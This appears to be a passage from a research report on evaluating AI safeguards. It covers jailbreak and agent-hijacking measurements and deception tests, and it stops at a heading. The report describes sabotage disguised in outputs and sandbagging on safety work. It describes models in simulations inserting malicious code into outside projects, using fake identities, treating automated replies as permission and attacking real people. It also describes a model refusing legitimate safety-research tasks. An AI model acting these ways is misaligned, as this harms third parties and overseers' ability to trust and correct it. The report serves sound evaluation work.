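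SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Many models answered all the harmless prompts, and the lowest score on these was 75%. The most cautious models scored somewhat lower on the harmless prompts, mostly because they refused borderline questions.

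The results suggest that developers can make models refuse far more of the dangerous requests without blocking much ordinary science. But scores on the harmless half of the benchmark are already close to the maximum. That half can still identify models that refuse far too much, but a set of only borderline questions would better distinguish among the rest. BioTIER also uses direct requests without jailbreaks, though SecureBio plans to add them, so a high refusal score isn't evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

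FORTRESS pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, a request for help repeating a crime might be paired with a question about the crime's history. This makes it harder for a model to score well by avoiding whole subjects. The benchmark covers political violence and financial crime as well as CBRN weapons and explosives, so a government interested in weapons would want a separate score for that part.

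Scale AI's scores from September 2025 cover models that are now old, but they show why the refusal rate for harmless requests is needed alongside the risk score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score in the main ranking, about 13, and refused 21% of the harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16 and refused only 7%. Scale ranked the two joint first on risk, but o3 would have been much less annoying to use. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.5% of the harmless requests and had a risk score of 74.

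Even a good pair of scores describes only one model, while a person looking for dangerous help can try several. If two models are given the same 100 dangerous requests and each answers a different 10, someone with access to both can get 20 answers. Marshall and colleagues argue for common boundaries across developers partly for this reason. A government could measure the problem by counting the requests that at least one widely available model answers.

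### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the difference the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers to the same requests with jailbreaks)

The draft version, 0.5, starts with 1,200 plain requests in twelve categories of harm, one of which covers CBRN and other indiscriminate weapons. A program then applies each of a set of known attacks to every request. The same AI grader marks the answers with and without the attacks, so a change in the marking standard can't produce the gap between the two scores.

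Researchers tested 39 open-weight models, whose names they withheld. The average share of safe answers fell by 19.81 percentage points under jailbreak attacks, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. Thirty-five of the models received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for ordinary safety, and for six of those the difference was two grades on a five-grade scale.

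A model can have a small gap because it already gave many harmful answers before the attack. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 55% to 50% has a gap of only 5, though half its answers under attack are harmful. Goel and colleagues report both scores along with the gap, and a government should do the same. For weapons, it should also use the figure for that category, since a model could do well overall and badly on weapons.

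The grader was not very accurate. In a check on 921 items, it missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. Goel and colleagues chose it because the alternatives were worse overall, and they accept that a finished benchmark would need a better one. With those error rates, the measured share of harmful answers is:

measured share = 0.829 × true share + 0.297 × (1 − true share)

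If the true share rose from 5% to 25% under attack, the measured share would rise from about 32% to 43%, so a real gap of 20 points would be measured as about 11. The average gap of 19.81 points may therefore be too small, provided the grader makes mistakes equally often on both sets of answers. If it makes more mistakes on jailbroken answers, the measured gap could instead be too large.

MLCommons grades models against a reference model, which partly compensates for a noisy grader because the same errors affect the reference. But "Good" then means about as safe as the reference model, and a government setting a pass mark for weapons requests would want a fixed standard.

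Goel and colleagues also say that the benchmark does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. The benchmark averages results over all the attacks, including those that rarely work, but an attacker would keep using the one that works.

### A separate score for each layer

A test of the finished product can't show whether the model's trained refusals or the separate filters blocked a request. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 shows why this distinction matters.

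OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before release. On a test made up of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, the versions with full safeguards refused every request. An early version with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1%. Earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% when tested in the same way, so the new model lacked a layer of protection that they had.

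| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full safeguards | 100% |
| Filters off, early version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards | 0% |

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, eleven days before the public release. With the filters off, the updated model refused every request. Outside testing led to a repair here, but a perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is weak evidence about how the model handles other dangerous tasks. OpenAI may have fixed a general weakness or only the part that this test exposed. Testing the model on new requests about related subjects would help show which.

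The model's lack of its own safeguard mattered even though the finished product blocked everything, because a jailbreak may get past the filters and companies sometimes switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, the early version of the model would have stopped almost nothing on this task.

Some of the early version's answers also fitted neither "refused" nor "complied". The model sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the user might apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. Graders need a rule for such answers before the test, since counting them as refusals would make the safeguard look better than it is.

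Testers should report the date of a score as well as the configuration, because companies can change their filters without releasing a new model. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its BioTIER study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more of the dangerous prompts, with no loss on the harmless ones. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less strict, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A government that tests a model only before release could soon be relying on a score for safeguards that have since changed.

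### Scores close to zero

The security company Gray Swan regularly updates its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which scores models on their resistance to jailbreaks. In early December 2026, the tracker covered 54 models on each of two private benchmarks, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations, and Gray Swan uses public contests to find new attacks. The score is the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break is an attack that gets past the safeguards.

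| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models came out in November 2026. Their scores differ by at most about four percentage points on chemistry and three on biology. In a Gray Swan contest that month, people attacked 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

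The leading models all score near zero, but the test can still distinguish some of them. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical score is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's, and about 300 independent attempts on each model would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. Distinguishing the two OpenAI models on biology, where they score 2.9% and 3.3%, would take nearly 30,000 attempts on each. A government could reasonably use results like these to group models into broad bands, but ranking them individually would imply more precision than the results have.

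Small differences in the success rate per attempt also grow when an attacker keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards about 13% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 44% of the time. After 50 attempts, the figures would be about 51% and 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed attack may achieve little, a company may close the account, and a skilled attacker can learn from each refusal.

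## How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

A fixed set of jailbreaks soon becomes a poor test of a safeguard, because developers train their models against it while attackers move on to new ones. Evaluators have therefore measured how much time or money skilled attackers, known as a red team, need to break a system.

### Old attacks and new ones

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, gives an idea of how much a list of known attacks can mislead testers. It covers hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, but testers face the same problem.

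The US centre ran AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests, on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest one succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the centre and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time on simulated office tasks that the red-teamers had set aside for scoring. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking and travel.

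A government that tested the model only against known attacks would have concluded that it was well defended. The new version was an improvement, but someone who studied it could do far more than those tests suggested.

CAISI also repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded by the 25th attempt, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the average gives sending a harmless email the same weight as running a malicious program.

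A public contest brings in more attackers than any institute employs. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that Gray Swan hosted and UK AISI helped analyze. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. Even a model that gave way once in 5,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed. The number of successful attacks is more informative, and it differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A test made up of attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are.

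### UK AISI's five principles

In February 2025, UK AISI published advice to developers on how to evaluate safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, for example that they must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. Preferably, say which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
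2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access to it, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and outsiders should gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
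5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why. Outsiders should be able to criticise the reasoning, and the developer might publish a redacted version.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in. Fixed lists are one of several kinds of evidence in the third step. But the steps do not specify how much effort a safeguard should withstand. The developer writes its own requirement in the first step, so a company could set an easy one and meet it. A government using the scheme as a test would have to write the first step itself.

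OpenAI has recently combined old attacks with new ones, in line with the third and fourth steps. For GPT-6 Astra, it checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, far more than any outside evaluator discussed here has reported spending.

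### Hours of expert work

UK AISI's red team records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI published four comparisons in December 2025.

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
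| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |

The widely repeated figure of a 40-fold rise in effort comes from the first row. The UK government described it as an improvement between "model generations", but it compares only two models, which UK AISI identifies only as A and B. The red team broke Model A with a publicly known attack, which worked on 98% of the biological requests. For Model B it had to develop a new and complicated attack, which worked on 89%. The ten minutes for Model A is therefore closer to the time needed to look up an attack than the time needed to develop one.

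Search times also depend a good deal on luck. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any minute of searching, one search that takes seven hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about two hours to more than 250. On the same assumption, with one search per model, the true ratio between the average times for A and B could be anywhere from barely above 1 to well over 1,000. Real searches probably vary less, since experts build on what they have already tried. Still, the direction of the difference is more reliable than the 40-fold estimate.

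Safeguards are harder to break for biology than for other subjects because companies have added monitoring designed specifically for biological misuse. Subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without annoying customers. A government therefore can't assume that a model with strong biological safeguards will block chemical or nuclear requests as reliably.

Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to break. In an earlier contest with Gray Swan, which UK AISI credits with finding 62,000 vulnerabilities, a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, attributed the progress mainly to companies' investment in defences (Davies, 2025). His team had by then broken every model it had tried.

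### Six hours in 2026

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company released the model in April with its "strongest set" of safeguards. The Decoder reports that UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that this included cases where the model was working as an agent over many turns.

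The six hours it took to break the safeguards on hacking may be a real improvement on the ten minutes UK AISI had needed for a non-biological subject on the earlier model. The comparison is loose because the models, and perhaps the subjects, were different. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Red-teamers can also do more in an hour than they used to. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own program to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot that the newspaper did not name, until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. With tools like these, the time needed to break a safeguard could fall even if the safeguard stayed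 the same, so one that still takes five hours to break a year later may have become considerably stronger.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures in dollars how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four leading models in July 2026.

The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half the requests were technical and hard to justify whatever the motive, and the other half were plainly harmful.

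Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the testers first tried each attack on eight requests in each subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones in that subject, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the subject. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost by random search |
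|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the two models that broke, the calculation is a simple division:

average cost = money spent testing the model / universal jailbreaks found

The figures imply that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

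No attack worked on the other two, so Timm and colleagues could calculate only a lower bound on the effort needed. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. Someone choosing attacks at random would then have to test more than 330 on average to find one that works, which the researchers estimated would cost more than $14,200. The bound depends on the number of attacks tried as well as on the models. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it about tenfold, even with the same safeguards.

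The average cost is also not quite what an attacker would pay, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled attackers who stop at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

They adjusted the result for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas. An attacker who runs a cheap screen on each attack before testing it in full would pay $102 to $206 to break Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and $307 to $581 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screen, the attacker would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

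The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, but the size of the gap between them changed. FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost varies more than a hundredfold is true when comparing $58 with the lower bound of $14,200. But for an attacker who tests everything in full, breaking Gemini on hacking costs nearly half of that lower bound. The real gap could still be much larger, because nobody knows what the two strongest models would cost to break.

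Biology is missing from these ranges because random search found no universal biological jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert found none for Grok 4.5 either, though ten such jailbreaks had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. However, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the impression that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every subject. That attack may have got some biological answers without reaching 75%. A government worried about biological weapons should look at the biology results, because all four models resisted attacks much better in that subject.

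### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking.

FAR.AI claims that a model which fails the standard is behind the state of the art, because the defences that would have stopped these attacks are public and more than one developer already uses them. It does not claim that a model which passes is secure. Setting a minimum this way is sensible because it avoids having to decide how much security is enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

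The claim that safeguards failed is weaker for chemistry and explosives, because FAR.AI's outside experts partly disagreed about whether the requests were clearly for misuse. A company might reasonably want to answer some of them. But for almost all of these requests, every model refused the request as harmful when there was no jailbreak, so the attacks did defeat safeguards that the companies had intended to work.

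The standard also covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to how the target responds, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. Because the standard is a very large fixed list, it will become less useful as developers train against it, and FAR.AI plans to revise it.

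### Whose hours and whose dollars

Effort measured in hours is hard to compare with effort measured in dollars. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, UK AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would cost $700 in labour, about a twentieth of FAR.AI's lower bound for the best models. But skilled people search much more efficiently than a program drawing attacks at random. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The lower figure for UK AISI's jailbreak therefore doesn't mean that Model B is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

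FAR.AI's prices also assume that the attacker already has its toolkit, and the modelled costs include only the fees for using the model. Timm and colleagues say that anyone without the toolkit can use the figures to compare models, but not as an absolute price.

UK AISI's hours come from testers who had spent two years attacking most of the leading companies' systems. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one on Model B, but a novice may not have to develop one. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, other people can use it with almost no effort until the company blocks it. The hours measure how hard a jailbreak is to develop, which matters most if the person who develops it keeps it private. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

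Neither measure shows how much harm a jailbreak could do; estimating that requires a model of the risk. UK AISI warns that a compliant answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to understand, although its universal jailbreaks generally produced answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI did not check accuracy. Timm and colleagues reply that jailbreaks used to make models' answers worse, but that recent research finds this effect is disappearing as models improve.

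### When a search finds nothing

Tests of GPT-5.5 show that a failed search for a jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. In the spring, UK AISI broke the model's safeguards against hacking in six hours. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 attacks on the same model and found no universal jailbreak in any subject, including hacking. The published results do not show whether OpenAI's updates had removed the weakness by then or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks was too weak to find it.

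OpenAI's own tests add to the doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose safeguards held. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, while its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures seem to measure the models' trained refusals without the separate filters that FAR.AI also had to get past. If so, Sol's good result against FAR.AI depended heavily on the filters.

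FAR.AI's grading may also have missed some successful attacks. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed. Compared with human reviewers, this method missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of other answers. If those error rates held for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% bar.

Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted successful jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect the comparison between models. After a second review, people found no real jailbreaks in a random sample of 200 answers from the strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The graders therefore probably didn't overlook many successes against those two models, though a sample that small could easily miss a rare successful attack.

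### How quickly the results age

FAR.AI tested in two rounds, two weeks apart, and the leaderboard appeared about two weeks after the second. By the second round, three of the four companies had newer flagship models. FAR.AI had also shown the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their defences. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A price of $58 may therefore have been out of date for some attacks by the time it was published.

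The hijacking experiment showed that fixing the published attacks does not necessarily make new ones hard to develop. Companies can also be slow to hear about a jailbreak because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

FAR.AI keeps its results current by updating the leaderboard as new models come out. This is affordable because an automated search costs a few thousand dollars per model, and a government could run one on every release. Expert red-teaming is slower and depends on a few people, so it makes most sense for models that the automated search fails to break.

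## Simulated scenarios that test for deception

Unlike a jailbreak, deception can occur without an attacker. To detect it, testers have to put the model in a situation where misleading somebody would help with its task, then judge from what it does and writes whether it was deceptive or mistaken. Sending harmful requests and counting refusals would not reveal it.

### Ability, tendency and plain error

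Deceptive ability is how well a model can mislead people when told to. Deceptive tendency, which researchers often call propensity, is how often it does so without being told to. A model that deceives well on instruction may still be honest otherwise.

A model can be capable of deception but have little tendency to deceive. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model, when instructed to, could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But the company found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions.

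UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing a model's tendencies as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing its abilities. A tester who wants to know whether a model can deceive may keep trying until it does, since one success shows that it can. But a success that took a lot of coaxing is poor evidence that the model tends to deceive.

Testers also have to separate deception from ordinary mistakes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of "honesty" measure whether a model's answers are correct, so a more accurate model can score higher without being more honest.

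### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Evaluators ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Separately, the evaluators send a "pressure prompt", such as a request for a press statement that would benefit from a false figure. They then make two comparisons:

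accuracy: does the belief match the truth?

honesty: does the statement under pressure match the belief?

A model has lied if it correctly gives the poverty rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 4% in the press statement. If it consistently answers 3% and also writes 3% in the statement, it is inaccurate but honest. An AI judge extracts the figure from each reply, and a program compares the figures. On 150 hand-marked examples, people's final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

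Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Among the ten they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. The pattern across models may last longer than these individual scores. Across 27 of the 30 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that second correlation may come from the scoring. MASK counts a reply as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict:

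honesty score = 1 − (lies / all examples)

If a small model has a belief about 60 of 100 facts, a large one has a belief about 90, and each lies on half of those facts, the small model scores 70% and the large one 55%, even though they lie equally often when they have a belief. Evasive replies also count as not lying, so a model could get a perfect score by evading every question. A government using MASK should also publish how often a model lies when it has a belief and how often it evades the question.

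MASK is weaker on intent. Ren and colleagues define lying as contradicting one's belief to make somebody accept the false statement, but they build this intent into the examples instead of testing for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of pressure prompt. Some are requests to produce disinformation or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. A model that complies is helping its user deceive other people, which is closer to a failed safeguard than to a tendency to deceive. Another kind tests whether the model will stand by a falsehood it told earlier, which is nearer to what most people mean by a dishonest model. MASK also leaves out deception by omission.

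### The parts of a simulated scenario

Most of MASK's prompts are short, whereas an AI agent may work for hours and mislead people through its actions. To test an agent, evaluators give it a goal and an opportunity to misbehave in a simulated environment, then use a rule to judge the transcript.

To test whether a model will sabotage safety research, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) casts it as a research assistant inside an AI company. The model might be asked to write training data that makes another model less inclined to preserve itself, and it could do the job badly on purpose. A second AI model, run with Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, plays the human colleague and invents the result of every command the first model runs. An AI grader then compares the transcript with descriptions of good work and sabotage for that scenario, and people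 review transcripts that it flags.

Sabotage of this kind is deceptive if the model presents deliberately poor work as its best effort, but openly refusing to do the work is not deceptive.

The evaluator can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model refuses or remarks that it may be in a test. One run can therefore have several branches, and the result depends on how testers count them. If a model sabotaged 5% of branches and each run had four independent ones, about 19% of runs would contain sabotage in at least one branch, but only 5% would contain it in the last branch. Souly and colleagues distinguish between the result on the last branch, on any branch and on average across branches.

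### Tests for sabotage of safety research

In November 2025, UK AISI published results for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A fuller case study also covers OpenAI's GPT-5. The testers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the model was working alone, and whether the research would change the tested model or a different one.

UK AISI found no sabotage. The grader flagged a few runs, but every one that people checked was a false alarm, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker because UK AISI could not see its chain of thought. The case study doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate how rare sabotage would have to be for the tests to miss it.

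Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused the work, including research that would make models less likely to report wrongdoing. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a UK AISI researcher format text for the test scenarios. These refusals weaken the reassuring result, because a model that declines a task has had no chance to sabotage it.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute had expanded the test to 297 scenarios, and the model worked alone in all of them. Again it found no spontaneous sabotage, and this time the two newest models almost never refused. If each scenario were run once and the scenarios were a random sample of such work, zero cases in 297 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. At a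 1% rate, a model that does thousands of research tasks a day would sabotage tens of them daily.

UK AISI also gave the models tasks in which an earlier agent had begun a sabotage attempt, and observed whether they corrected or continued it.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Disguised it, among relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
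| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | none to count |

The right-hand column is the better measure of deception. It covers cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, and shows how often the model's chain of thought discussed sabotage while its output presented the work as benign. If those shares held for all continued sabotage, Mythos Preview would have covertly continued the sabotage in about 4.5% of cases and the two 4.6 models in roughly 0.3% or fewer. The models differ far more in deception than in sabotage, and UK AISI does not know why.

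A continuation test supplies the bad intention, so it can't show that a model would form one itself. But the test is realistic for companies where one model takes over another's unfinished work. Clean results for Claude models also don't carry over to other developers' models. For example, Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra quietly underperformed on safety research.

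### GPT-6 Astra and outside software projects

UK AISI based its next scenarios on real incidents in which agents undergoing hacking tests had attacked outsiders. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports how Astra behaved in a similar simulated situation before the model's release.

The model's goal was to break into a particular machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions listed the parts of the network it could attack, which did not include the public internet. It also received a summary of earlier work, which described everything tried so far as a failure. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, so the model could attempt a supply-chain attack, reaching the target indirectly by inserting malicious code into an outside open-source project.

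*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes 100 scenarios that an AI model wrote. The testers ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's hacking filters off. Nothing in the instructions suggested attacking an outside project. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, on a smaller set of scenarios.

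Even if all five runs of a scenario came out the same way, Astra's rate would have a margin of error of about nine points, much less than the gap between its rate and Sol's. The true rates in these scenarios may be higher for all the models, because some runs ended before the model had managed to open an account on the simulated project site.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later compared eight models on a set of 100 such scenarios and recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not complete an attack.

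| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
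| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work, so its score may reflect a lack of ability. A more capable model with the same tendency could score much higher. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it should not attack, though this may be partly because it suspected a test.

### Which of this behaviour is deception

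The headline rates count attempts to deliver malicious code to a project outside the permitted targets. Such attempts break the rules even if the model announces them.

Astra used deception to try to get the code accepted. It created fake identities to submit its contributions and sometimes sent harmless ones first to build trust. It wrote explanations that concealed what the code did, and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. Some evidence suggests it knew these messages were misleading. In one excerpt from its chain of thought, it described leaving out a relevant detail as "deception intentional".

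A run can involve deception without ending in delivery. If the model set up a false identity and then got stuck, the run would count towards a deception rate but not towards the 29%. UK AISI recorded each stage separately, so a government that wants to measure deception should use the stages at which the model misled people.

Astra was surprisingly open with its operator. On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early testing, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Souly and colleagues did not report a version in which the operator refused permission, which would have helped distinguish a convenient misreading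 of the reply from outright disobedience.

When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in the same ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the original behaviour therefore depended on loosely worded limits. The four remaining cases are the clearest examples of rule-breaking.

With Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues examined a harder case, in which the model made false statements in its own reasoning. They recreated the point at which the model was about to attack a software maintainer and added facts to its notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, the model usually acknowledged, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. When the notes also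 explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This resembles MASK's comparison between a statement and a belief, although Mythos 5 may have had no settled belief to conceal. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning" rather than lying, because the model often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated but never gave clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real. For example, it argued that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too.

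The comparison also depends on which question the model is asked. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. Only three showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour when the question was whether the maintainer was real. Testers who infer a model's belief from one question could easily get it wrong, so MASK's practice of asking several questions is worth copying.

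### The comparison with talking apes

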